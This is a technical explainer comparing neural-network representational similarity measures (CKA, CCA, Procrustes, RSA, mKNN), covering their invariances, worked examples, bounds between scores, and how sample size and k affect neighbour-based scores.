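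An invertible linear map turns A into B by dividing the first neuron by ten and multiplying the second by ten. No linear map turns A into C, because C contains $u_3$ and A does not. But $u_3$ is small, and A and C are otherwise identical.

| Measure | A–B | A–C | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.00 | 0.50 | A–B |
| PWCCA, weights from A | 1.00 | 0.91 | A–B |
| Linear predictivity ($R^2$) | 1.00 | 0.99 | A–B |
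| SVCCA, 99 percent of variance | 0.00 | 1.00 | A–C |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.20 | 0.99 | A–C |
| Linear CKA | 0.02 | 0.9999 | A–C |

Here Procrustes similarity is $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ for scaled tables, the same score as in the previous example.

Kornblith and colleagues show where the gap between CCA and CKA comes from. Write $u_i$ for the principal directions of one network and $\lambda_i$ for their squared strengths, and $v_j$ and $\mu_j$ for those of the other. Then

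$$\text{mean squared CCA}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2,\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}$$

Both formulas add up the same squared overlaps between directions, but CKA weights each overlap by the squared strengths in the two networks. A and B share both directions, and each overlap has weight $1\times0.01$, so the total is 0.02. A and C share only $u_1$, but that overlap has weight $1\times1$, so the total is 1. Dividing each total by 1.0001 gives the CKA scores in the table.

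SVCCA belongs to the CCA family but ranks the pairs here the same way as CKA. The pattern $u_1$ accounts for 99.01 percent of the variance in A, so the usual cut-off of 99 percent drops $u_2$. With a cut-off of 99.5 percent, SVCCA would keep both patterns and give the same scores as mean CCA, reversing its ranking.

There is also a continuous path between the two answers. Klabunde and colleagues describe a measure by Williams and colleagues that partly evens out the strengths before aligning the tables. For a centred table it uses

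$$X_\alpha=X\left(\alpha I+(1-\alpha)(X^\top X)^{-1/2}\right)$$

At $\alpha=1$ the scores in the table don't change. At $\alpha=0$ all directions have equal strength, and the measure ignores every invertible linear map. In our example, the strength of 1 stays at 1 and the strength of 0.1 becomes $t=1-0.9\alpha$. The similarity after alignment is then $2t/(1+t^2)$ for A–B and $1/(1+t^2)$ for A–C. These are equal at $t=0.5$, or $\alpha\approx0.56$, where both pairs score 0.8. Below that value of $\alpha$, A–B is the closer pair, and above it A–C is. (The crossing point depends on the overall scale of the activations, which this measure does not ignore for $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.) Nothing in the three networks favours one side of 0.56 over the other, so choosing a side requires deciding how much a faint direction should count.

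### Distortions that keep the order of distances

Other changes alter the distances between inputs but preserve their order, such as replacing every distance by its square root. In general, no linear map of the neurons can do this to the distances, so the order from strict to loose doesn't cover such changes. mKNN ignores them because it uses only the order of the distances, but CKA is affected by them.

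Suppose four inputs p, q, r and s lie on a line at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7 in network A. In a new network B, the squared distance between any two inputs equals their distance in A. This happens when the inputs lie along a path with steps of length 1, $\sqrt2$ and 2, each at right angles to the others. In a new network C, the inputs lie on a line again, at 0.6, 0.5, 3 and 7, so p and q have switched order and almost merged, while r and s are where they were in A.

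| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B | Distance in C |
|---|---|---|---|
| p and q | 1 | 1.00 | 0.1 |
| q and r | 2 | 1.41 | 2.5 |
| p and r | 3 | 1.73 | 2.4 |
| r and s | 4 | 2.00 | 4.0 |
| q and s | 6 | 2.45 | 6.5 |
| p and s | 7 | 2.65 | 6.4 |

The distances in B have the same order as in A, so every input keeps its nearest neighbour and mKNN with $k=1$ is 1.0. In C the nearest neighbour of r changes from q to p, while the other three inputs keep theirs, so mKNN is 0.75. CKA reverses the ranking, with 0.958 for A–B and 0.979 for A–C. It depends on squared distances, so the remote input s has the most influence, and B pulls s much closer to the other inputs while C leaves it in place.

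The disagreement in this example depends on whether a measure uses the sizes of the distances or only their order. The difference between local and global measures doesn't fully explain it, because RSA with Spearman correlation uses the order of all six distances and still agrees with mKNN, a local measure, scoring 1.00 for A–B and 0.89 for A–C.

### What agreement on one relation implies about another

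*From Plato to Aristotle* turns this into a general ordering. It asks which relation among the inputs a measure needs to know, and whether one relation determines another. The table runs from the most detailed relation to the least. (Procrustes is an addition to the paper's list. On centred activations its formula also depends only on distances.)

| Relation among the inputs | Measures that need nothing more |
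|---|---|
| All distances | Procrustes without scaling |
| All distances, up to a common factor | Linear CKA, Procrustes with scaling |
| All squared distances, up to a factor and an added constant | RSA with squared distances and Pearson correlation |
| The order of all distances | RSA with Spearman correlation |
| For each input, the order of the others by distance | mKNN at every $k$ taken together |
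| For each input, its $k$ nearest neighbours | mKNN at one $k$ |

Each relation determines all those below it if no two distances are equal (Proposition 1 of the paper). Each step of the proof discards some information. Multiplying the distances by a positive factor and adding a constant does not change their order. The order of the inputs around p is the overall order restricted to pairs that include p. The $k$ nearest neighbours of p are the first $k$ inputs in that restricted order.

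Exact agreement on one relation therefore implies exact agreement on every relation below it. If linear CKA is exactly 1, all distances are proportional, so RSA and mKNN must also be 1. The reverse does not hold, since A and B in the last example have an mKNN of 1 at every $k$ but a CKA of only 0.958.

A CKA of 1 implies an mKNN of 1 if both measures use the same activations, but real scores are never exactly 1, and a high CKA does not imply a high mKNN. A and C have a CKA of 0.979 but differ in one of r's neighbours, because two inputs are almost equally far from r in C. Even with a CKA of 1 on raw activations, mKNN can be below 1 if the neighbours come from uncentred activations scaled to length 1, because shifting the activations affects only mKNN.

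The relation between the minimum spanning tree and the neighbour sets does not fit into a single column. The tree is the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the inputs. It depends only on the order of all distances, and it neither determines the neighbour sets nor follows from them. For example, suppose inputs lie in a row at 0, 1, 2 and so on, with one extra input to their left. The tree is the same chain whether the extra input is at −0.5 or at −100, but the nearest neighbour of the input at 0 is the extra input in the first case and the input at 1 in the second.

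The order of each input's neighbours does not determine the tree. For example, suppose four inputs lie near the corners of a rectangle with sides 2 and 1. The top side has length 2 in both networks, but the bottom side has length 1.9 in the first and 2.1 in the second. Each input's neighbours are in the same order in both networks, but the tree includes the bottom side in the first network and the top side in the second. The tree depends on which of these two sides is shorter, and no single input's list contains both lengths because the sides have no input in common.

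Mean CCA does not fit into the column either. A CKA of 1 implies a mean CCA of 1, because the two networks then span the same directions. But a perfect mean CCA does not imply a perfect mKNN, or the reverse. A stretch can change an input's nearest neighbours without lowering mean CCA, and moving s from 7 to 8 in network A changes no nearest neighbour but lowers the correlation with the original positions.

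### How distortion and noise affect CKA

The difference between two networks usually combines a distortion with some noise. *From Plato to Aristotle* separates the two. Let $D_A$ and $D_B$ be the tables of squared distances in two networks, and write

$$D_B=\varphi(D_A)+R$$

Here $\varphi$ is an increasing function that acts on every distance in the same way, and $R$ is the part that no such function explains. If the entries of $R$ are independent with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, Proposition 3 in the paper states that with many inputs

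$$\text{CKA}(D_A,D_B)\approx\frac{\text{CKA}(D_A,\varphi(D_A))}{\sqrt{1+\sigma^2/\varsigma^2}}$$

where $\varsigma$ is the typical size of the entries of $\varphi(D_A)$ after centring. The numerator is the CKA score that the distortion would produce on its own, and the denominator is the further loss from noise.

Small amounts of noise barely lower CKA. Noise a tenth as large as the spread of the distances lowers it by 0.5 percent, noise half as large as the spread lowers it by 11 percent, and noise equal to the spread lowers it by 29 percent.

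mKNN responds in the opposite way. The distortion $\varphi$ has no effect on it, and noise matters only when it carries an input across the boundary between the $k$ nearest inputs and the rest. But the distances on either side of that boundary are often very close. For $k=10$ and data of moderate dimension, the paper puts the typical gap between the tenth and eleventh squared distances at a few percent. Noise that CKA hardly registers can therefore replace many neighbours.

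The assumption of independent noise is unrealistic because moving one input changes all of its distances at once, as with p and q in network C. The formula predicts the direction of the effect better than its size.

A strong enough distortion can take CKA almost to zero while every neighbour stays the same. The paper constructs a family of distortions that push all distances towards the same value and preserve only their order. In the limit, CKA falls to

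$$\sqrt{\frac{\text{PR}}{m-1}}$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs and PR is the participation ratio, an estimate of how many directions the activations effectively vary along. With ten effective directions and 1,024 inputs, CKA would be about 0.10 and mKNN would be 1.

Training can produce such distortions, at least in theory. In the same paper, two idealised networks learn to recognise which inputs belong together, one with the InfoNCE objective and the other with a spectral contrastive objective. Given enough data, both networks put all distances in exactly the same order, but a squared distance of $D$ in one is $2(1-e^{-D/2t})$ in the other, where $t$ is a setting of the objective. Their CKA stays below 1 however much data they receive. In networks trained on images with the same two objectives, however, even the neighbours differed in all 64 pairs. A fitted increasing function removed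 a median of only 15 percent of the difference left by a straight-line fit, compared with 100 percent in the theoretical case.

Curved distortions explain even less of the difference between existing vision and language models. The researchers fitted increasingly flexible functions to the squared distances of 136 vision–language pairs. Replacing a straight line with an arbitrary increasing function explained a further 0.04 percent of the difference at middle layers and 0.12 percent at the last layer (medians over pairs). The square-root distortion shows what can happen, but similar distortions are not the main reason these models differ. A straight-line relation can still matter, because adding a constant to all squared distances keeps their order but changes CKA.

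### Which invariance suits which question

Whether a change to a layer matters depends on what will use the layer's activations. In the example with $u_1$ and $u_2$, A has $u_2$ at strength 0.1 and B has it at strength 1. A new linear readout can recover $u_2$ from either network, with a weight of 10 for A and 1 for B. If the activations are exact and the weights are unrestricted, the two networks are equally useful for this readout.

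A penalty on large weights removes this equality. With a ridge penalty $\lambda$, the best readout recovers a fraction $s^2/(s^2+\lambda)$ of the full size of $u_2$, where $s$ is the strength of $u_2$ in the network. For $\lambda=0.01$, this fraction is 99 percent for B and 50 percent for A. Stretching the activations can therefore change what a penalised readout recovers, while rotating them has no effect because the readout's weights can be rotated to match without becoming larger.

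A fixed later layer cannot adapt when the representation is rescaled or rotated. If the layer was trained with $u_1$ at strength 1 and receives it at strength 0.1, its input along $u_1$ shrinks to a tenth. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) shows that a network's outputs stay the same when the representation and the later weights change together, but not when the representation alone rotates. Invariance to either change therefore assumes that the later weights can adapt.

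Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, put this in general terms. They fix a family of predictors $\mathcal V$, such as all linear readouts, and define the usable information in a representation $Z$ about a target $T$ as

$$I_{\mathcal V}(Z\to T)=H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid\varnothing)-H_{\mathcal V}(T\mid Z)$$

The two terms on the right are the lowest prediction losses that the family can reach without $Z$ and with $Z$, respectively. Two representations are equivalent for this family and target if neither adds usable information once the other is available. Networks that differ for a restricted family can be equivalent for a more flexible one.

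Their result about targets resembles the ordering of relations above. If the predictors are unrestricted, two representations that carry the same information about a detailed target also carry the same information about any coarser version of it. Representations that are equivalent for telling dog breeds apart are also equivalent for telling dogs from cats, but the reverse need not hold. The comparison also has to run in both directions. Applying a layer maps its input to its output, but the reverse map may not exist, because the layer may have discarded information.

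The examples suggest the following matches between questions and measures.

| Question | Changes that make no difference | Measures to consider |
|---|---|---|
| Can an unrestricted linear readout extract the same information? | Invertible linear maps | Mean CCA, linear predictivity |
| Is the information equally easy to extract with small weights? | Rotations and reflections | Procrustes, linear CKA |
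| Does a search for similar items return the same results? | Distortions that keep each input's neighbours | mKNN |
| Do individual neurons respond to the same things? | Reordering of neurons | One-to-one or soft matching |
| Can one layer replace another without retraining? | None | Swapping the layers and checking the outputs |

### Should linearly equivalent networks count as the same?

Many researchers want a single answer to how similar two networks are, so they have argued about which invariance is right in general. Khaous and Wisniewski observe that invariance has dominated the debate because nobody had an external standard for a good score. Intuition cannot settle the debate because, as Ding and colleagues point out, the people who design the measures start from incompatible intuitions.

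The argument for ignoring all invertible linear maps is that the next layer can undo them. If that layer computes $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, replacing $X$ by $XA$ and $W$ by $A^{-1}W$ leaves the result unchanged for any invertible $A$. Raghu and colleagues concluded in 2017 that a measure should ignore such maps. On this view, A and B in the first example have the same content in different notation, so a measure should treat them as the same.

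Kornblith and colleagues object that training does distinguish stretches from rotations. Gradient descent, the standard training method, learns fastest along the directions in which its inputs vary most, so stretching the activations changes what a network learns and when. Rotating them does not if the starting weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, as is common, because training then follows the same paths with the same probabilities.

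They also argue that strength carries information. Networks trained from different random starts have similar large principal components. Distances between activations depend mostly on those components and are useful in practice, for example for transferring the style of one picture to another. A measure that ignores all linear maps gives the same score to two networks that match only in their largest components as to two that match only in their smallest. It also gives every network the same score when the layer has at least as many independent neurons as there are inputs.

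These arguments show that strength is informative about training, but not that it matters for what a trained network does. In some cases it reflects only the random starting weights. *From Plato to Aristotle* demonstrates this with linear autoencoders, small networks that compress their input and reconstruct it with linear maps. Under plain gradient descent, none of 48 pairs of runs agreed on neighbours, scaled distances or CKA within the chosen tolerances, however much data they had. The runs did come to span the same directions, which is what mean CCA measures. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training, removed the arbitrary stretch, and the runs then agreed on all of these criteria from about 4,000 examples upwards.

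When larger image networks were trained with weight decay on 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of runs agreed on scaled distances between the nine numbers that feed the final linear map. Runs trained without weight decay still agreed on neighbours, which the researchers had not predicted. So the case for ignoring stretches is strongest for networks trained without any penalty on their weights, because with weight decay a difference in strength is more likely to be meaningful.

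Rotation invariance is a compromise, and some of its critics think it ignores too much. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (2026) calls it a reasonable requirement for a summary of deep representations. But Klabunde and colleagues point out that rotating word representations with interpretable axes, such as one that runs from "dark" to "bright", destroys the meaning of those axes.

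Most networks also apply their activation function to each neuron separately. ReLU, for instance, sets negative values to zero, so no linear change after it can reproduce the effect of a general rotation before it. *Relative Representations* (2024) notes that for ReLU, GELU and sigmoid, three common activation functions, the only linear changes that have an equivalent after the function are reorderings of the neurons combined with a rescaling of each one. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) argues that these are the smallest set of maps needed to connect the first half of one network to the second half of another without losing accuracy.

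As Kornblith and colleagues point out, a measure that ignores both rotations and the rescaling of single neurons ignores every invertible linear map. This is because any invertible matrix is a rotation or reflection, followed by a rescaling of each axis, followed by another rotation or reflection.

Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, prove that under certain conditions the choice matters less. Suppose that two networks are linearly equivalent at two adjacent layers, measured before the activation function. With ReLU, each neuron leaves a kink in the next layer's response where its input crosses zero, and no invertible linear map can remove a kink. The kinks in the two networks must therefore coincide, which forces the neurons to match one to one, apart from rescaling. The share of matched neurons is at least

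$$\frac{\text{number of neurons the task forces the layer to use}}{\text{width of the layer}}$$

If a task requires 80 of 100 neurons, at least 80 percent of them match. The guarantee is weak for layers with many spare neurons. It also does not apply to a Transformer's residual stream, the running sum to which every block adds its output.

Even a perfect match between neurons does not bring CKA into line with the linear measures. One network may contain more copies of a neuron than another. Suppose the first has one neuron for $u_1$ and one for $u_2$, both at strength 1, while the second has nine copies of the $u_1$ neuron and one of the $u_2$ neuron. Mean CCA and linear predictivity are both 1, because a linear map can discount the copies. Linear CKA is

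$$\frac{9+1}{\sqrt{1^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{9^2+1^2}}\approx0.78$$

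## Why do measures that ignore the same things still disagree?

An invariance determines which pairs of networks get a perfect score, but not how far the score drops for other pairs. Two real networks never match perfectly, so measures with the same invariances can still rank pairs differently. The four measures that ranked eleven language models so differently on Winogrande all ignored rotations, reflections and uniform scaling.

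Linear CKA and Procrustes are a good test case, because on centred and scaled activations they ignore the same changes. They even use the same information. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023), in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations*, prove that the Procrustes similarity $P$ (the nuclear norm $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*$ for scaled tables) also follows from the inner-product matrices $K$ and $L$ that CKA compares, with no rotation to find:

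$$P=\frac{\operatorname{Tr}\big[(K^{1/2}LK^{1/2})^{1/2}\big]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Tr}K\,\operatorname{Tr}L}}$$

So when CKA and Procrustes rank pairs differently, the reason must be how they weight the contents of the same two matrices.

### Strengths and squared strengths

Any centred table of activations is a sum of uncorrelated patterns across the inputs, each with a strength (its singular value). Suppose two networks share the patterns $u_1, u_2, \dots$, with strengths $a_i$ in $X$ and $b_i$ in $Y$. If $U$ is the matrix with these patterns as columns, then

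$$X=U\,\mathrm{diag}(a_i)\,V^\top,\qquad Y=U\,\mathrm{diag}(b_i)\,W^\top,\qquad X^\top Y=V\,\mathrm{diag}(a_ib_i)\,W^\top$$

where $V$ and $W$ contain the weights of the patterns in each network's neurons. The singular values of $X^\top Y$ are therefore the products $a_ib_i$. Procrustes adds them up, while CKA adds up their squares. With the denominators included,

$$P=\frac{\sum_i a_ib_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}},\qquad \text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i a_i^2b_i^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^4}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^4}}$$

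Both formulas are cosines, but Procrustes compares the two lists of strengths, while CKA compares the two lists of squared strengths, which are the variances along the patterns. Squaring gives the strongest patterns more weight in CKA.

For an example, take three new networks:

- Network A has one pattern of strength 1 and ten patterns of strength 0.3.
- Network D has only the strong pattern, still at strength 1.
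- Network E has all eleven patterns, but the strong one is down to 0.6.

| Measure | A–D | A–E | Closer pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.962 | 0.924 | A–D |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.725 | 0.969 | A–E |

The ten weak patterns hold 47 percent of the variance in A, so their loss in D is a large change under Procrustes. They make up only 7 percent of the sum of squared variances that CKA uses. CKA therefore rates E, which has one weakened pattern, as less similar to A than D is, even though D has lost ten.

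Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derive what happens when noise of equal variance replaces one pattern. If $\lambda_i=a_i^2$ is the variance along pattern $i$ and pattern $k$ is replaced, then with many inputs

$$P\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i}{\sum_i\lambda_i},\qquad \text{CKA}\approx\frac{\sum_{i\ne k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

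The loss is proportional to the pattern's variance for Procrustes and to the square of that variance for CKA. For mean CCA it doesn't depend on the variance at all, since each of the $p$ patterns counts for $1/p$. Applied to network A, and extended to several patterns at once, this gives:

| Replaced by noise | Mean CCA | Procrustes similarity | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weak pattern | 0.91 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
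| All ten weak patterns | 0.09 | 0.53 | 0.93 |
| The strong pattern | 0.91 | 0.47 | 0.07 |

Procrustes lies between the other two. It takes 12 of these weak patterns to outweigh the strong one under Procrustes, and 124 under CKA. (SVCCA has a cut-off instead of a smooth weighting, for example after the ten strongest components in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025).)

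Cloos and colleagues tested the two formulas on recordings from five experiments with monkeys. They replaced one principal component at a time, and the scores followed the predicted curves closely. They also started from random noise and gradually changed it to raise its similarity to a reference with two components. The stronger component appeared in the data first under both measures. The weaker one appeared at a much lower score with Procrustes than with CKA, unless the two components were about equally strong.

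The weighting explains why Ding and colleagues had to delete more of a BERT layer's small components before CKA detected the change than before Procrustes did. It also predicts that the measures will respond similarly when the largest component is removed, because it is the biggest term in both sums. *Geometric Stability* (2026) reports that Procrustes responded much like CKA when the leading components were removed from synthetic data. The two measures diverge when many weak components together are about as large as a few strong ones.

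This matters when researchers rank models by their similarity to a brain. Cloos and colleagues trained recurrent networks, which process inputs step by step, on two tasks that monkeys had performed, and compared them with the monkeys' neural recordings. Different measures ranked different networks closest to the recordings. They also gave different results on whether most networks did better than a simple baseline, which was each neuron's average time course with all differences between experimental conditions removed.

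### Which combinations of scores are possible?

Even if two measures weight patterns differently, a high score on one might still guarantee a high score on the other. To test this, Cloos and colleagues used recordings from a monkey's frontal eye field as a fixed reference and searched for artificial data with a chosen pair of scores against it, such as a high CKA score and a low Procrustes score. They repeated the search for a grid of target pairs and outlined all the combinations they reached.

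Artificial data with a high Procrustes score always had a high CKA, but data with a high CKA could have a wide range of Procrustes scores. The second finding is firmer because the search for such data produced examples. The first depends on the search not finding any data with a high Procrustes score and a low CKA, and the search may have got stuck before reaching it.

Yamins and Nayebi prove what looks like the opposite: a CKA close enough to 1 forces a low Procrustes error. Their bound is on the distance left after the best rotation and a rescaling. In terms of $P$, it implies

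$$P^2\;\ge\;1-\sqrt{\frac{2r\,(1-\text{CKA})}{\text{PR}}}$$

Here PR is the participation ratio (the effective number of directions) of the wider layer, and $r$ is the rank of the difference between the two rescaled inner-product matrices. $r$ can be as large as the sum of the two layers' widths.

The two results are compatible because the theorem gives a strong guarantee only when CKA is very close to 1. For A and D, the rank is 11 and the participation ratio is 3.3. With a CKA of 0.962, the theorem guarantees a Procrustes similarity of at least 0.706, and the actual value is 0.725, close to that minimum. A guarantee of 0.95 would require a CKA of 0.9986. The requirement is stricter in wide layers. For two layers of 768 neurons with about ten effective directions, $r$ can reach 1,536, and the theorem then guarantees nothing until CKA exceeds 0.9967. The bound tightens faster near 1 if the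 rank is fixed and no direction's variance can become arbitrarily small. Researchers rarely see such high CKA scores when they compare separately trained models, so the wide range that Cloos and colleagues found is the better guide in practice.

We can also derive a guarantee in the other direction. Scale both tables to Frobenius norm 1 and rotate $X$ into its best match with $Y$. Then $\lVert X-Y\rVert_F^2=2-2P$ and $\lVert X+Y\rVert_F^2=2+2P$. Since

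$$K-L=\tfrac12\big[(X-Y)(X+Y)^\top+(X+Y)(X-Y)^\top\big]$$

the norm of $K-L$ is at most $2\sqrt{1-P^2}$. The norm of $K$ is $1/\sqrt{\text{PR}_X}$, and likewise for $L$, so

$$\text{CKA}\;\ge\;1-2\,(1-P^2)\sqrt{\text{PR}_X\,\text{PR}_Y}$$

This bound depends on PR, the effective number of directions, whereas the bound of Yamins and Nayebi depends on $r$, which also counts every faint direction. When a few directions dominate, PR is far smaller than $r$, and Procrustes constrains CKA much more than the reverse, which fits the asymmetry in the recordings.

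The scale also causes part of the asymmetry. Cloos and colleagues report Procrustes as $1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos P$, which preserves the ranking but makes high scores harder to reach. A score of 0.9 means $P=0.988$. This score guarantees a CKA of at least 0.85 when each network has three effective directions, but almost nothing about CKA when each has twenty.

A high Procrustes score therefore doesn't guarantee a high CKA score. Suppose we compare a network that has one pattern of strength 1 and 4,000 patterns of strength 0.1 with a copy that lacks the strong pattern. The strong pattern holds about a fortieth of the variance, so $P$ is 0.988, or 0.90 on the scale of Cloos and colleagues, but CKA is 0.53. Cloos and colleagues limit their claim to the dataset they searched, and it shouldn't be extended to layers whose variance is spread over thousands of directions.

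Harvey and colleagues give bounds that hold for all scores:

$$\frac{\text{CKA}}{\sqrt{r_Xr_Y}}\;\le\;P^2\;\le\;\min(r_X,r_Y)\cdot\text{CKA}$$

where $r_X$ and $r_Y$ are the ranks of the two tables. If both tables have rank 1, $P^2$ equals CKA and the measures must agree on every ranking. With more directions the bounds loosen quickly. For A and D, whose ranks are 11 and 1, they only place $P$ between 0.54 and 0.98.

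Harvey and colleagues also found two- to threefold differences between the two scores, and concluded that we should not expect the measures to behave similarly in practice. That conclusion is too strong for rankings, because their numerical comparison used random matrices, and CKA and Procrustes ranked Treny Ortega's models of scientific text in much the same order. The bounds show how much disagreement is possible, but measuring how much occurs requires real networks.

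The difference can also be described by what a linear readout can recover from the activations. *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey and Lipshutz, 2024) shows that CKA measures how well the best readouts from two networks agree on average over many decoding tasks. The Procrustes distance sets an upper limit on how far apart the best readouts can be. A small Procrustes distance therefore means similar readouts, but the converse holds only when the participation ratio is low.

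### What a high score implies about regression

A rotation followed by a rescaling is one of the linear maps that regression can choose. The best such map leaves a share $1-P^2$ of the variance unexplained, so

$$R^2\ge P^2$$

whichever network predicts the other. The bound is exact for predicting A from D, where both sides are 0.526. Together with their theorem about CKA, this is how Yamins and Nayebi show that a CKA near 1 also forces near-perfect linear prediction.

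They also prove that perfect prediction guarantees nothing about CKA. The proof again uses copied neurons. If one network has $M$ copies of a first neuron and one of a second, and the other has one copy of the first and $M$ of the second, linear predictivity is 1, but

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{2M}{M^2+1},\qquad P=\frac{2\sqrt M}{M+1}$$

With nine copies, CKA is 0.22 and the Procrustes similarity is 0.60. Both approach zero as $M$ grows, but CKA falls faster because it squares the effect of the copies.

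The joint searches by Cloos and colleagues gave the same one-way relation between Procrustes and ordinary regression. It disappeared when they added a penalty on large weights and tested the predictions on experimental conditions left out of the fit. The regression score could then be high or low regardless of the Procrustes score. This result is consistent with the theorem because, although Yamins and Nayebi refer to ridge regression, their proof allows every affine map and measures the fit on the inputs used to fit the map. A penalty rules out some of these maps, and a map that fits one set of conditions may fail on another. Studies that compare models with brains usually report the penalised, held-out version, so the theorem doesn't cover most published scores.

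### RSA and CKA subtract different averages

RSA with Euclidean distances also has the same invariances as CKA, but this isn't enough to make the two agree more with each other than with ridge regression. Yamins and Nayebi cite these correlations from Soni and colleagues' comparison of many models with brain data: 0.64 between RSA and CKA, 0.67 between ridge regression and CKA, and 0.73 between ridge regression and RSA.

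A squared distance contains more than an inner product:

$$\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2=\lVert x_i\rVert^2+\lVert x_j\rVert^2-2\langle x_i,x_j\rangle$$

The first two terms depend only on how far each input lies from the centre. We get CKA if we subtract the average of every row and column from each network's table of squared distances, which removes those two terms, and then take the cosine between the two tables. Pearson correlation subtracts only each table's overall average, which leaves the two terms in.

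RSA and CKA can give very different scores for the same two networks. Suppose that in both networks, half the inputs lie at the centre and the other half lie on a sphere around it in ten dimensions, in directions that are unrelated between the networks. Two inputs on the sphere are usually far apart, two at the centre coincide, and mixed pairs are in between. Both networks share this pattern, so RSA with squared distances and Pearson correlation is about 0.83. With many inputs, CKA is close to zero because an input's direction in one network doesn't predict its direction in the other.

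Cloos and colleagues also searched for joint scores of RSA and CKA, and found the two measures mostly independent, in that a high score on one did not require a high score on the other. The measures became equivalent when they centred RSA's tables of distances by row and column and then compared them by cosine. Two versions of RSA also diverged when the only difference was whether they compared their tables by cosine or by correlation.

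In real models, by contrast, CKA is often higher than RSA. *Back into Plato's Cave* compared vision models with language models on ImageNet pictures and detailed captions, and expressed each score as a share of the score between two vision models. CKA was 83 to 92 percent of that level, and RSA only 51 to 58 percent. When the study kept only the strongest components of both representations, RSA was highest, at 0.75, with just three components, which carried 80 percent of the weight in CKA. RSA fell to 0.55 as the weaker components were added back. These components were more than noise, because adding them kept raising each model's agreement with its own full representation. Vision and language models thus agree on the few components that dominate CKA, while RSA gives more weight to the many weaker ones on which they don't agree.

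### The same neighbour measure at two scales

Two mKNN scores can disagree even though they use the same formula and so have the same invariances, because the same $k$ covers a different fraction of the inputs when the number of inputs changes. The ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1 percent of 1,000 inputs, but the closest 0.001 percent of a million. The score on a million inputs therefore tests whether the networks agree about much smaller differences.

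*From Plato to Aristotle* makes this precise with what it calls the crossing law. The law concerns one input's $k$ nearest neighbours in the first network and a boundary at some distance $\vartheta$ from the same input in the second network. Let $X(\vartheta)$ be the number of those neighbours that lie outside the boundary, and $Y(\vartheta)$ the number of other inputs that lie inside it. The number of neighbours that differ between the networks always lies between $X(\vartheta)$ and $Y(\vartheta)$.

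If the boundary lies just beyond the $k$-th nearest input in the second network, exactly $k$ inputs are inside it. Each old neighbour that left has therefore been replaced by one newcomer, and $X$ and $Y$ both equal the number of replacements. Moving the boundary outwards can only lower $X$ and raise $Y$, and moving it inwards can only do the opposite.

For two fixed networks and independently drawn inputs, there is a boundary at which $X$ and $Y$ have the same expected value $\kappa$, provided the distances vary continuously. The expected number of replaced neighbours is then within $\sqrt{\kappa/2}$ of $\kappa$, so for one input

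$$\text{expected overlap}\approx1-\frac{\kappa}{k}$$

Averaging over all inputs gives mKNN. The ratio of $k$ to the number of inputs $m$ determines where the boundary lies, so adding inputs while keeping $k$ fixed moves the boundary closer to the input.

Two hypothetical pairs of networks show how this can reverse a ranking. The networks in the first pair sort the inputs into the same 100 well-separated categories of equal size, but arrange the inputs within each category in unrelated ways. In the second pair, one network spreads the inputs evenly over a plane and the other stretches that plane 5.8 times along one axis. A circle around an input in one network corresponds to an ellipse around it in the other. A circle with the same centre and area as that ellipse overlaps half of it, whatever their size.

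| Inputs | $k$ | Same categories | Stretched plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,100 | 10 | 1.00 | about 0.5 |
| 110,000 | 10 | 0.009 | about 0.5 |
| 110,000 | 1,099 | 1.00 | about 0.5 |

With 1,100 inputs, each category has 11 members, so an input's ten nearest neighbours are the rest of its category in both networks. With 110,000 inputs, each category has 1,100 members, so the ten neighbours come from 1,099 candidates and match between the networks only by chance. The first pair ranks above the second in the first and last rows and far below it in the middle row.

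Real pairs also lose overlap at different rates as the set grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* measured mKNN on sets of 256 to 16,384 photographs with $k=10$. The median for vision–language pairs fell from 0.091 to 0.0085, or by about a third each time the number of images doubled. The drop per doubling was about 14 percent for pairs of vision models and below 1 percent for copies of one language model trained from different random starts.

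*Back into Plato's Cave* extended the range to 15 million inputs. For one vision model and one language model, mKNN fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with $k=10$, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with $k=1$. Pairs of models trained on the same kind of data still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger sets. With $k$ set to one hundredth of the number of inputs, the vision–language score stayed stable.

The choice of $k$ also affects whether stronger language models score as closer to the vision model. That trend faded on about a million inputs with $k=10$, but it returned when $k$ was a hundredth of the number of inputs. So two studies that both report mKNN can rank the same models differently if one uses more data.

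Keeping $k/m$ fixed makes scores from different datasets more comparable, though less so for very small $k$. In the photograph experiments, medians for $k=10$ and $k=100$ at the same ratio were within 4 percent of each other, while those for $k=1$ differed by up to 19 percent. This is consistent with the crossing law, whose error relative to $k$ is largest when $k$ is small, but the results don't test the law's numerical predictions. The researchers had planned to predict mKNN on new data from the distances in both networks, but they dropped the test when none of their methods for estimating the crossings passed a preliminary check.

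## When do sample size, width or the choice of layer create the disagreement?

Two measures can also disagree because researchers estimate the scores from a limited number of inputs. The resulting error can change a ranking only if it affects some pairs' scores more than others. Some errors do this because they depend on how wide the layers are or how many layers the networks have, and these errors affect CKA and mean CCA far more than mKNN or RSA. They can therefore reorder the pairs under one measure but not under another.

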